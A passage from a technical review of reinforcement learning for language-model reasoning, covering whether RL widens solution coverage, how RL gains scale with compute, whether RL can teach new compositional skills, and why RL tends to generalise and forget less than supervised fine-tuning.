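The experiment on the real model is more persuasive. It shows that the plateau at 3,000 steps was partly due to using 16 rollouts per prompt. But the researchers also doubled the maximum context to 16,384 tokens for all further training, so some of the improvement over the old checkpoint may come from longer answers. Higher maths scores also don't show whether the trained model could solve problems that its predecessor never could.

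### Does coverage shrink and then grow?

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, try to reconcile the two sides by arguing that each describes a different stage of training. Early on, RL raises the probability of good answers that the model already samples often, and coverage may shrink. Once those probabilities are near their maximum, they rise more slowly. If the model then samples a better but rarer answer, training shifts probability towards it, and coverage can grow.

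They derive this from the expected change in a token's raw score, or logit:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v] = \eta\,\pi(v)\Big[(1-\pi(v))A(v)-\sum_{u\neq v}\pi(u)A(u)\Big]$$

where $\pi(v)$ is the token's probability and $A(v)$ its advantage. The factor $\pi(v)$ keeps rare tokens almost still, while $1-\pi(v)$ slows down common ones as they approach certainty. In a simulation with three options, the common good option first rises and then gives way to the rare one.

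This requires the rare option to earn a higher reward than the common one, but in RLVR two correct answers usually earn the same reward. The account fits better if the options are methods with different success rates. Suppose a common trick gives the right answer 60% of the time and a rare general method gives it 95% of the time. Once the model uses the trick almost every time, the average reward is about 0.6, so the trick's advantage is about zero and the general method's is about +0.35.

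That second stage can be very slow. In the two-output model from earlier, a trick that starts at 10% takes about 22 time units to reach 50% against an option that always fails. A general method that starts at 0.1% then takes about 2,900 units to reach 50% against the trick, roughly 130 times as long. A run could therefore look finished for most of its length before the better method became common.

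In their experiments with real models, Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 maths problems and compared ordinary GRPO with GRPO-N, a version that learns only from rollouts that score below their group's average. On AIME 2025, the base model and ordinary GRPO each solved 14 of the 30 problems (46.7%) within 256 attempts, while GRPO-N solved 20 (66.7%). These scores compare finished models, so they don't directly test whether coverage falls and then recovers within one run.

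The evidence for two stages during training comes from entropy, which measures how varied the model's outputs are. Entropy fell steadily under GRPO but fell and then rose under GRPO-N and another method, GSPO. However, entropy does not measure coverage. Khatri and colleagues found that two runs with different batch sizes had nearly identical entropy at each step, but the larger batch did much better on other benchmarks. Entropy also declined overall in all their experiments. A direct test would measure pass@k at regular intervals over several thousand steps. Yue and colleagues measured it at intervals from step 150 to step 450 and saw only a decline.

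### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues asked how far more training can raise the score on problems like those in the training set. They first gave an 8-billion-parameter model a round of SFT on worked reasoning, then trained it with RL on about 52,000 maths problems. Every 100 steps, they tested it on 1,000 held-out problems with 16 attempts each. They found that its average success rate $R$ after $C$ GPU-hours followed an S-shaped curve:

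$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting success rate and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the number of GPU-hours needed to reach half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, which gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and then continued training to 100,000 GPU-hours. The later results closely followed the curve. With the fitted values of $C_{\text{mid}}$ (10,909) and $B$ (1.70), the model would have 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. Another doubling would bring it to 99.3%.

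The ceiling depends on the model and training recipe. The fits below come from ScaleRL runs and have a margin of error of about two points, estimated from repeated runs.

| Run | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, standard recipe | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Same model, answers up to 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Same model, 2,048 rollouts per step | 64.5% | 10,909 |
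| Llama-4 Scout, a larger model | 71.0% | 4,242 |

Longer answers and larger batches slowed the early gains but raised the performance ceiling, so a short comparison could make the worse recipe look better. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling of an early recipe from 52% to 61%, though it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place. The larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the RL computation. Some recipes became unstable before they reached a plateau. This happened to a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's after 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many answers exceeded the length limit.

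Khatri and colleagues measured average success, not coverage, so their ceiling doesn't mark the limit of what the model can solve in many attempts. But we would expect this flattening if RL runs out of problems that the model solves only some of the time. With the total batch size fixed, using 8, 16, 24 or 32 rollouts per prompt made little difference to the fitted ceiling, which stayed between 58.5% and 61.0%. BroRL used 512 rollouts per prompt, far more than any of these settings.

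The gains from longer training can also become narrower. In runs with small batches, performance on other benchmarks stopped improving while the score on held-out problems from the training set kept rising.

An S-shaped curve always has a ceiling, but a curve without one may fit early data equally well. Cheng and colleagues fitted their 200-step runs with both an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of computation, and both fitted almost perfectly. When they extended the runs to 350 steps, the model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on maths and code flattened out. Predictions were more reliable for maths than for coding and planning. The first 200 steps were therefore enough to forecast the next 150 fairly well in maths, but not to tell whether a ceiling existed.

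### Ord's estimate of the returns

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares the gains from more RL training with those from more inference, the computation a model uses to answer a question. Using benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models, he estimates that RL training must grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference. Each tenfold increase in RL training therefore brings about half the gain of a tenfold increase in inference.

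The essay version, *How well does RL scale*, extends the comparison to pretraining. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining computation as the last. Based on two earlier estimates, inference computation would have to grow about 1,000-fold for a similar improvement. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so its computation would have to grow about 1,000,000-fold. Ord calls this an educated guess.

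He attributes the rapid progress of recent reasoning models to the small amount of RL they started with, which left room for large increases. That room could disappear quickly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL took 3.75% as much computation as its pretraining, so a 27-fold increase would make the two about equal, and a 10,000-fold increase would take 375 times as much computation as the pretraining.

The small amount of information in each reward can't fully explain such poor returns. If RL were always 1,000 times less efficient than another method, it would need 1,000 times as much computation to reach any given level of performance, but a further tenfold increase would still bring the same gain as it would for the other method. The gain from each tenfold increase shrinks only if RL becomes less efficient as it is scaled up. Longer answers may be one cause. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average response grew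 from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps. If response length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total computation grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the computation allows only 10 times as many steps.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that there is little data on RL scaling and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. The lack of data is an especially serious problem for the factor of 1,000,000, which combines a slope read from a few published results with separate estimates about inference. Ord's claim that returns shrink is better supported than his numbers, because the ScaleRL runs show the same pattern on a different kind of model and with much better measurements.

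### What laboratories have disclosed

AI labs have published little about how much computation they use for RL. Khatri and colleagues cite DeepSeek's figures for R1-Zero, OpenAI's statement that RL computation grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and xAI's report of a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Only DeepSeek's figures show how RL computation compares with pretraining, since a tenfold increase could take RL from 1% of pretraining computation to 10%, or from 10% to 100%.

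According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reported in its 2026 announcement of Muse Spark that training scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps. If so, each doubling of the number of steps brings the same gain, and a fixed number of extra steps brings less as training continues. Training scores also don't show how much of the gain carries over to new tasks.

Other figures are outside guesses. They range from about 20% of training computation to more than half for leading models, and people who repeat them admit that they have no reliable source. Even a confirmed share would not measure how much RL contributes to a model's abilities. A company that divides its budget well spends on each stage until an extra dollar brings the same benefit at every stage. It could spend 20% on RL because further gains from pretraining have become very expensive, even if pretraining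 supplied nearly everything the model knows.

Comparing released models doesn't give a clean estimate either. Between two releases, a laboratory may change the pretraining data, mid-training, SFT examples, network size, tools and answer length, as well as the amount of RL. These changes also interact, because a better starting model succeeds more often and so gains more from the same RL. To isolate the effect of RL, a laboratory would have to publish results for checkpoints from several points in one RL run, all tested with the same tools and answer-length limit.

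DeepSeek-R1-Zero's large gain on AIME 2024 comes closer to such a test than most comparisons between products, because it happened in a single RL run on one base model. But the trained model also wrote much longer answers than the base model. The gain therefore came from both better reasoning per token and more tokens, and the final score doesn't show how much each contributed.

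## Can RL teach a skill the starting model lacks?

RL can teach a skill from scratch, at least in board games. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random weights and no human games to copy, and it learned chess, shogi and Go well enough to beat the strongest programs of its time. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, contrast this success with the growing doubt that language models learn anything new from RL. Since RL in general isn't limited to reweighting what a model can already do, the doubt must rest on how language models are trained.

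### What AlphaZero had

AlphaZero's network looks at a position and gives a probability $p$ to each move and an estimate $v$ of who will win. Before each move, a search program uses the exact rules of the game to try out hundreds of continuations, and from these it calculates better move probabilities $\pi$. Once the game has ended with result $z$, training lowers

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

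plus a small penalty on large weights. The second term has the same form as the SFT loss, with the search in the role of the teacher. If the search finds that a neglected move wins, the network learns to play that move even though it would hardly ever have chosen it. On-policy RL on a language model has no such teacher.

Self-play also removes the problem of getting a first success. When two players choose moves at random in Go, one of them still wins, so there are successes to learn from at once. The win rate then stays near half, as Patel noted. A Go player has at most 362 options per turn, while a language model chooses each token from about 100,000. Games also take so little compute that a computer can play millions of them.

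A model that writes a proof in English has almost none of these advantages. If it started from random weights, it would almost never earn a reward. A weak proof gets no reward for being slightly better than another weak proof. No program can reliably check a half-finished argument in prose, so it's hard to search for promising beginnings. A formal proof language such as Lean supplies exact rules but not the first successes. Language models get those from pretraining, so experiments on new skills have to control what the model already knew.

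### Teaching the parts and rewarding the combination

Yuan and colleagues used RL to train a model to combine functions that transform strings. One function might reverse a word and another might write it twice, so applying both in that order turns "cat" into "tactac". They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the single functions by next-token training. They then ran RL only on problems that nest two functions and tested the model on deeper nesting. They report that accuracy rose from near zero to 30% with three functions and to 15% with four.

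RL on single functions alone made the model better at those functions but did not teach it to combine them. Rejection fine-tuning (SFT on the model's own correct solutions) on the same two-function problems did not produce the gain either. Li and Liu recommend this kind of comparison for isolating RL's contribution.

Compounding reliability, the sceptic's explanation for ProRL's jumps, doesn't fully account for this result. If the model had got each function right 90% of the time before RL and had chained them without trouble, it would have solved 73% of the three-function problems. It solved almost none, so it lacked a dependable way of chaining functions. After RL, it solved 30% of three-function problems, which corresponds to 67% reliability per function, and 15% of four-function problems, which corresponds to 62%. Reliability per function was roughly constant, as we would expect if the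 model had learned a step it could repeat.

The model must have had some ability to chain functions before RL, though. Yuan and colleagues trained only on the model's own rollouts, so some early attempts at two-function problems must have succeeded. Llama's pretraining data also presumably included a lot of code, in which nested function calls are common. RL seems to have made the model chain functions regularly and succeed at depths where it used to fail.

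The habit also carried over to a different task without practice in combining that task's basic skills, provided the model knew those skills. This transfer is better evidence that the model learned a general method than another gain on string tasks would be.

### When combination fails

*Select and Improve* (2026) found a more limited effect. It used chains of small calculations in a finite field, a number system in which arithmetic wraps around as on a clock face. In each part, the model has to calculate a result or work backwards from one, and later parts use earlier answers. RL on chains of three to five parts brought large gains when SFT had included two-part chains, but no improvement when SFT had covered only the separate parts.

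*Select and Improve* says its results are in tension with those of Yuan and colleagues, but different starting success rates may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues rewarded two-part chains, which their model could sometimes complete. *Select and Improve* rewarded chains of at least three parts, and a model that has never chained anything may complete none of those. RL on two-part chains, without any chains in SFT, would test this.

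*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that RL on single skills may not teach a model to combine them, although RL on combined tasks improves the single skills too. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used the string task again and varied which functions and combinations SFT and RL each supplied. RL improved substantially on SFT at several depths, and the paper attributes this to SFT examples and RL together.

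*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of ordinary maths problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next, trained models on these pairs with RL, and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 40% of the chains after RL on separate problems and 69% after RL on pairs. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 58% and 78%. Both models could already solve many of the chains without training on pairs, so the gain is in reliability rather than a new skill.

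Some combinations are harder than others even when they contain the same number of steps. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown puzzles and represented each solution as a tree. What models learned through RL carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to tree shapes absent from training. Models learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones. They remained unreliable on expressions nested on the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)), possibly because a model writing from left to right has to commit to the first number before it has worked out the rest.

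In maths, *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL often raised models' accuracy above 69% on isolated skills, but in almost all cases the models failed when a problem needed two of those skills together. Models could combine skills only when the skills were closely related and RL had reinforced both well. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* examined what a model must learn before RL. The model's task was to simplify expressions through small rewriting steps. With RL, it combined these steps into longer procedures and reused them. Rejection fine-tuning explored as much but produced many invalid shortcuts. RL succeeded only when pretraining had already organised the steps into working procedures, and having seen the individual steps was not enough.

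Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) used synthetic problems to control all three training stages in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They report that RL raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were at the model's "edge of competence", meaning hard but still within reach. RL could transfer a skill to an unfamiliar setting if pretraining had included a little material from that setting, but not if it had included practically none.

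### From no successes to nearly all

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for a task that the starting model never solves. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes programming puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game about sorting robots that carry strips of coloured tape. They invented a text notation for the game, so no model could have seen programs in it. One kind of instruction removes the colour at the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that colour, and the other adds a colour to the end.

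In the HAS family of puzzles, a program must accept every tape that contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue, and reject all others. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Those 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence.

Sun and colleagues tried three kinds of reward on the 742 training puzzles:

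- With a reward only for programs that passed every test, the model learned nothing.
- With partial credit for each test passed, the reward rose for about 100 steps and then stalled. Fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test.
- With partial credit as a warm-up, followed by the pass-or-fail reward, the model stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then climbed quickly to nearly 100%.

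The combined schedule worked although neither reward worked alone. Partial credit moved the model towards programs that were nearly right. But a program can pass many tests by accepting or rejecting almost everything, so partial credit gave too little incentive to fix the last errors. The strict reward provided that incentive once a few programs were good enough to earn it.

Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", a term for abrupt generalisation after a long flat period. The two-output model's curve has the same shape, so the shape doesn't prove that the language model had a sudden insight. Each step used 768 rollouts, so at a 0.1% success rate, an average step would contain fewer than one success.

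The solution method is also more familiar than the notation. Sun and colleagues compare Manufactoria to building finite-state automata, which are machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read input. A HAS program needs one state for each amount of the pattern it has matched so far. A model trained on computer science texts has probably seen that method many times, and the prompt explained the notation and gave an example. RL may therefore have taught the model to express a familiar method in an unfamiliar language. Even so, the model went from no successes in thousands of attempts to near-perfect accuracy without being shown a solution to a HAS puzzle.

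Practice on easier puzzles could replace the warm-up, but only if they were the right puzzles. After some basic training, one copy of the model practised on puzzles about matching repeated patterns, and another on about equally difficult puzzles that treat the tape as a binary number. The first copy then mastered HAS almost completely, while the second stayed at a low success rate. Partial credit did not always help either. On a harder family called PREPEND, the reward rose a little and levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution.

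DELTA also tests transfer with programs that simulate a bouncing ball. Sun and colleagues trained the model on six separate features, such as gravity, a rotating box or several balls, using only a pass-or-fail reward. This time the starting model solved a few of the easy cases.

| Test | Success after RL |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as training | 70–85% |
| Slightly harder | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
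| Hard | below 10% |
| New combinations of two features | 60–70% |
| Unusual motion, such as perfectly periodic bouncing | near zero |

Before RL, the model scored near zero on the new combinations. Sun and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *OMEGA*, suggest that programs are easier to combine than maths skills because a programmer can combine two modules without inventing a new argument. They interpret the result in the last row as a failure to discover new kinds of solution. But a correct general simulator should handle a ball that bounces straight up and down, so fragile code may cause some of those failures.

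### Hints that fade out

In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) helped the model by including two solved examples in half of the prompts at the start of training. They steadily reduced that share to zero, so by the end the model had to work without examples.

One experiment used Q, a terse programming language used in finance, and a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had extra pretraining on Q. Before RL, the model solved none of the 136 test problems in five attempts each. Showing it examples raised its success rate to only 0.4%. Ordinary GRPO, with partial credit for each test passed, reached 5.0%, and GRPO with examples that were gradually phased out reached 26.3%.

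Ordinary GRPO mostly taught the model to write valid Q. The share of valid outputs rose from 3% to 89%, but many of those programs ran and did the wrong thing. With the examples, slightly fewer programs were valid (81%), but far more were correct. The examples showed how Q's constructs fit together without solving the problems in the prompt, and RL could then reinforce the attempts that used those constructs well.

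With GRPO, the method improved 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models on all five puzzle types tested, but with another RL algorithm, it lowered the Qwen model's success rate on a matrix puzzle from 8.7% to 1.7%.

### A teacher at the edge of coverage

The curriculum method of Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, aims directly at large-$k$ coverage. Each of its three rounds has the same steps:

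1. Sample the model 256 times on every training problem to find those it solves rarely or never.
2. Run SFT on a teacher model's solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems.
3. Run GRPO on problems chosen to be difficult but not all out of reach.

Cai and colleagues applied this to five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, the starting models had failed to solve 538 test problems in 256 attempts each. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these and failed on 38 that the starting models had solved, a split too uneven to be chance.

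There are two reasons to doubt that RL alone produced this gain. First, training on the teacher's solutions is distillation, which can widen coverage without any RL. Each model was trained on only 60 to 103 of these solutions over three rounds, but a few examples can change a model's habits substantially. Second, Cai and colleagues compared their method with the starting model and with ordinary RLVR, and neither comparison isolates the teacher's effect. They would have needed to compare it with a model trained only on the teacher's solutions.

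The starting scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is a distilled reasoning model, yet it solved only 15.2% of MATH500 on its first attempt. Qwen2.5-7B solved 40% of the AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues found solutions to 23 of the 30 (77%), though they allowed more attempts. An unsuitable prompt or a tight length limit could have kept the models from showing abilities they already had, which training then restored. Some of the figures also disagree. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages imply 53 unsolved problems, but the reported count is 86. The direction of the result may well be right, but its size is uncertain.

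### Longer chains of medical facts

*Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (Kansal and Jha, 2026) tested composition on medical questions. A knowledge graph stores each fact as a link between two concepts, such as a drug and a disease it treats. A question that requires three linked facts has three hops. Kansal and Jha trained Qwen3-14B on questions with one to three hops and tested it on questions with two to five.

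One copy of the model was trained with SFT on all 24,660 training questions. Another was trained with SFT on 19,660 of them and RL on the other 5,000. The copy trained with RL scored 7.5 points higher on four-hop questions and 11.1 points higher on five-hop questions, although neither copy had trained on questions with that many hops.

Both copies answered the same questions, so the comparison is good evidence that RL helped, but it is much weaker evidence that RL supplied a missing skill. The RL-trained copy answered 89.3% of the five-hop questions correctly, which means the SFT copy already answered about 78%, well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The RL-trained copy also scored highest on five-hop questions, so the number of hops is a poor measure of difficulty here.

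The path reward gave credit for naming the concepts on the correct path through the graph, but did not check whether the model connected them correctly. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, SFT alone scored 70.9%. Adding RL with a reward based on whether answers were right or wrong raised this to 79.5%, and adding the path reward raised it to 82.2%, so most of the gain from RL didn't depend on the graph. RL without SFT reached at most 70.2%, which suggests that the model needed to learn the medical facts, or at least the style of reasoning, before RL could help much.

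### How much of the answer the help contains

All of these experiments gave the model something besides a verdict on the hard problems themselves.

| Task | Before RL | Outside help | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, three nested functions | Near zero | Earlier training on single functions; RL on pairs | 30% |
| Sun and colleagues, HAS | 0% in 128 attempts | Notation in the prompt; credit for each test | About 100% |
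| Sun and colleagues, PREPEND | 0% | The same | 0% |
| Agashe and colleagues, Q | 0% in five attempts | Pretraining on Q; credit for each test; solved examples | 26.3% |
| Cai and colleagues, maths | 538 problems unsolved in 256 attempts | A teacher's solutions to other problems | 226 of them solved |
| Kansal and Jha, five-hop questions | About 78% | SFT on facts and reasoning; credit for naming concepts | 89.3% |

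The kinds of help differ in how much of the solution they contain. A teacher's solution spells out the method, so RL only has to make it reliable. A solved example shows the method applied to another problem. Easier tasks let the model practise the method, provided they need the same one. Partial credit for tests reveals the least, because it measures how closely a program behaves as required without showing how to write a better one. It reveals much less than Clay and colleagues' dense reward, which encoded the steps of the derivation.

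HAS is the strongest case for RL on this scale because the model found the programs itself, although the designers supplied the notation and the tests. The 226 maths problems are a weaker case, despite the larger number of tasks, because SFT on the teacher's solutions may explain most of the model's success on them.

Help does not replace RL. Solved examples alone raised the Q model to only 0.4%, and partial credit alone almost never produced a complete HAS program. In both cases, the help brought the model close enough for RL to find successes, and RL then produced the remaining improvement.

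### Is there a clear counterexample?

The strongest form of the reweighting claim holds that RL can only make a model favour solutions it could already produce in a realistic number of attempts. HAS contradicts this. The results on string problems with three and four functions also contradict it, though less dramatically. These results come from models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on artificial tasks, but a single exception is enough to disprove a claim about what RL can never do.

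None of the language-model experiments clearly contradicts a narrower claim, that RL can combine and strengthen parts the model already has but can't invent a part it lacks. In each success, the model plausibly had the parts already: the string functions, the idea of a finite-state automaton, the elements of Q or the medical facts. When a task seemed to need something more, as with PREPEND and the new strategies in *OMEGA*, RL usually failed. AlphaZero developed its skill without any such parts, but its search could find better moves than the network would have chosen.

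The failures don't prove the narrower claim. RL might succeed on PREPEND with a larger model, a longer run or a better sequence of easier puzzles, just as HAS looked impossible until Sun and colleagues changed the reward. It is also hard to say what counts as a missing part. Suppose Yuan and colleagues had used a function name without ever telling the model what it meant. If the function reversed a word, the model would sometimes guess this, and RL could attach the name to an operation the model already knew. If the function required an operation the model could not carry out, no guess would succeed, and the model would first have to assemble that operation from smaller steps it could perform. An experiment that removed such an operation from pretraining, and then rewarded the model only for results, would test the claim much more directly than any of these studies.

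## Does RL learn general rules where supervised fine-tuning learns examples?

After RL on pairs of functions, Yuan and colleagues' model could also chain three or four, which looks like learning a rule from examples. Several researchers argue that this is typical of RL, and that SFT tends to tie a model to the examples in its training data. They test this by changing the rules of the training task, trying the model on a different subject, or checking whether it has kept its earlier abilities. Papers often call success at any of these "generalisation", but a model can do well at one and badly at another.

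### A card game with changed rules

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a language model that also accepts images, on two tasks. In the first, the model gets four playing cards and has to make 24, using each number once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of these cards. For example, an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king make 24 as 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 under the training rule and as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 under the test rule. The prompt always states which rule applies.

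In the second task, the model follows directions through city streets. In training, it gives its turns as compass directions such as "northeast", and in the test it has to use relative directions such as "slightly left". The researchers also changed what the model saw, testing it on red cards after training on black ones and on new cities after training on New York.

They first trained the model with some SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either RL or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each.

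| Test | Starting model | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in words, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards in a picture, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation in words, relative directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images, relative directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards in a picture, red suits | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

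RL raised every score and SFT lowered every score, but the sizes of these changes need careful interpretation. The two tests with relative directions are scored on single steps, and no model completed more than 1% of whole routes when using relative directions with images. The new-cities test has only 18 routes. RL raised the number completed from 3 to 14, while SFT lowered it by one.

The gains on the card game also depended on retries. The model usually had five attempts at each hand, with feedback from a checker after each one. RL added 5.99 points under the new rule in runs that allowed ten attempts, but 0.48 in runs that allowed only one.

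RL did not work without SFT in these experiments. When Chu and colleagues applied it directly to the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses and the checker could not extract an answer from them. Too much SFT was also a problem. One checkpoint had overfit so strongly to compass directions that it got fewer than 1% of steps right with relative ones, and RL did not fix this. That RL run rewarded only compass directions, so it gave the model no training signal to improve on relative ones.

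### What the SFT model learned

The starting model already got 80.8% of steps right with relative directions. Most of the gap between RL and SFT on that test therefore comes from SFT destroying an ability the model already had. RL still added 11 points, which shows that practice with compass directions made the model better at navigating with relative ones.

"Memorises" isn't quite the right word for what the SFT model did. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but their test doesn't measure copying. A model that treats every king as 10 has learned a rule that works on hands it has never seen. It fails the test because it applies that rule even when the prompt says otherwise.

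There is a plausible reason why SFT would do this more than RL, though Chu and colleagues did not test it. The model has to list the value of each card before it gives an equation. In SFT, every example with a king raises the probability of writing "10", even when the model is already nearly certain to write it. In RL, once all the rollouts write "10", the updates that raise and lower that probability roughly cancel, as Morris and colleagues argued for phrases that have nothing to do with success. RL then mostly changes the steps that separate good equations from bad ones.

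The SFT data may also have been unusually poor. Each example response to a card hand contained the cards, their values and a finished equation, with none of the trial and error a person would need to find it. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), reports that several studies have found that models fine-tuned without written reasoning perform much worse or generalise poorly. When Chu and colleagues included earlier mistakes and the checker's messages in the SFT prompts, the score under the new rule still fell, though the response format had no place for written working.

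So RL kept this model responsive to a rule stated in the prompt, but SFT on bare answers did not. This is good evidence about how well each method works when the rules change, though it comes from one model and two tasks.

### Staying close to the starting model

If SFT did its damage by erasing abilities, we still need to explain why RL erases fewer. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They then tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, common sense and programming. The RL runs used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty.

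A single SFT run can look bad because of a poor learning rate, so the comparison used dozens of models trained with different settings and took the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping old skills. As the new skill improved, scores on the old benchmarks stayed almost flat with RL but fell with SFT. The fall was sharpest when the new task was maths, where even a small gain came with a large loss on the old benchmarks.

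The researchers then looked for something that would predict the loss. The size of the weight changes and their sparsity did not do so consistently. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the old model $\pi_0$ and the new model $\pi$, averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

This is useful in practice because a developer can measure it without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

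A controlled test of the idea used a small network that reads handwritten digits. Its new task was to say whether a digit is odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even digit, so the network could be perfectly accurate in many ways. Suppose the network sees a 4 and initially answers "4" 60% of the time, "8" 12%, "6" 8% and, wrongly, "9" 20%. The last column below gives the KL divergence of the new answers from the old ones, in the same direction as the RL penalty.

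| Correct way to answer | "4" | "8" | "6" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old proportions | 75% | 15% | 10% | 0.22 |
| Always give the likeliest answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Always give a label chosen by somebody else | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.53 |

SFT can end up in the last row because its labels come from outside the network. RL learns from the network's own answers, so it tends to stay nearer the top row. In this experiment, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about a second task, recognising clothes.

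Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which labels would give full accuracy with the smallest possible KL divergence. When they ran SFT on those labels, the network forgot less than it did with RL. The table suggests that this is because RL without a KL penalty favours the most common right answer over the others, which moves the network further than necessary. A model trained with SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model forgot about as little as the RL-trained model did.

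RL differs from SFT in using the model's own samples and in learning from failures. In a comparison of four training objectives designed to separate these effects, GRPO and a simpler method that learns only from successes both stayed closer to the starting model than training on fixed data did. Using the model's own samples therefore seems to matter more for retention than learning from failures does, though learning from failures probably explains much of RL's accuracy advantage over SFT on correct samples.

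The evidence for KL divergence as a general law of forgetting is weaker in language models, where it explained 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the lower figure to noisier measurements. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* quotes only the 96% figure. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, which would explain about 27% of the variation in a straight-line fit. It also reports cases where a larger divergence did not mean more forgetting. In Rojas Nunez and colleagues' experiment, the RL-trained model moved further from the original than the SFT model did but kept more of its earlier abilities.

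The evidence that RL usually causes less forgetting than SFT is stronger than the evidence for why. *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, by Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), also suggests that RL causes less forgetting. According to the summary in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), GRPO seems to amplify what a model can already do with milder changes to its parameters, while SFT can overwrite old skills. *Retaining by Doing* also found that SFT causes less forgetting when it uses text produced by RL, so a developer can get much of RL's protection against forgetting by choosing the right data for SFT.

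### Judging is easier than producing

Staying close to the starting model helps explain what RL preserves, but not why RL often does better on new cases of the task itself. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) starts from a puzzle about RLHF. A developer could train the language model directly on the human comparisons. Training a reward model on them first can lose information from the comparisons but cannot add any, yet it usually gives better results.

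Sampling from the model can't create information by itself either. For any model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

so rewarding every sample equally changes nothing on average. Swamy and colleagues also prove that, if the reward model and the language model can represent exactly the same preferences and training finds the true optimum, the direct route and the detour lead to the same model.

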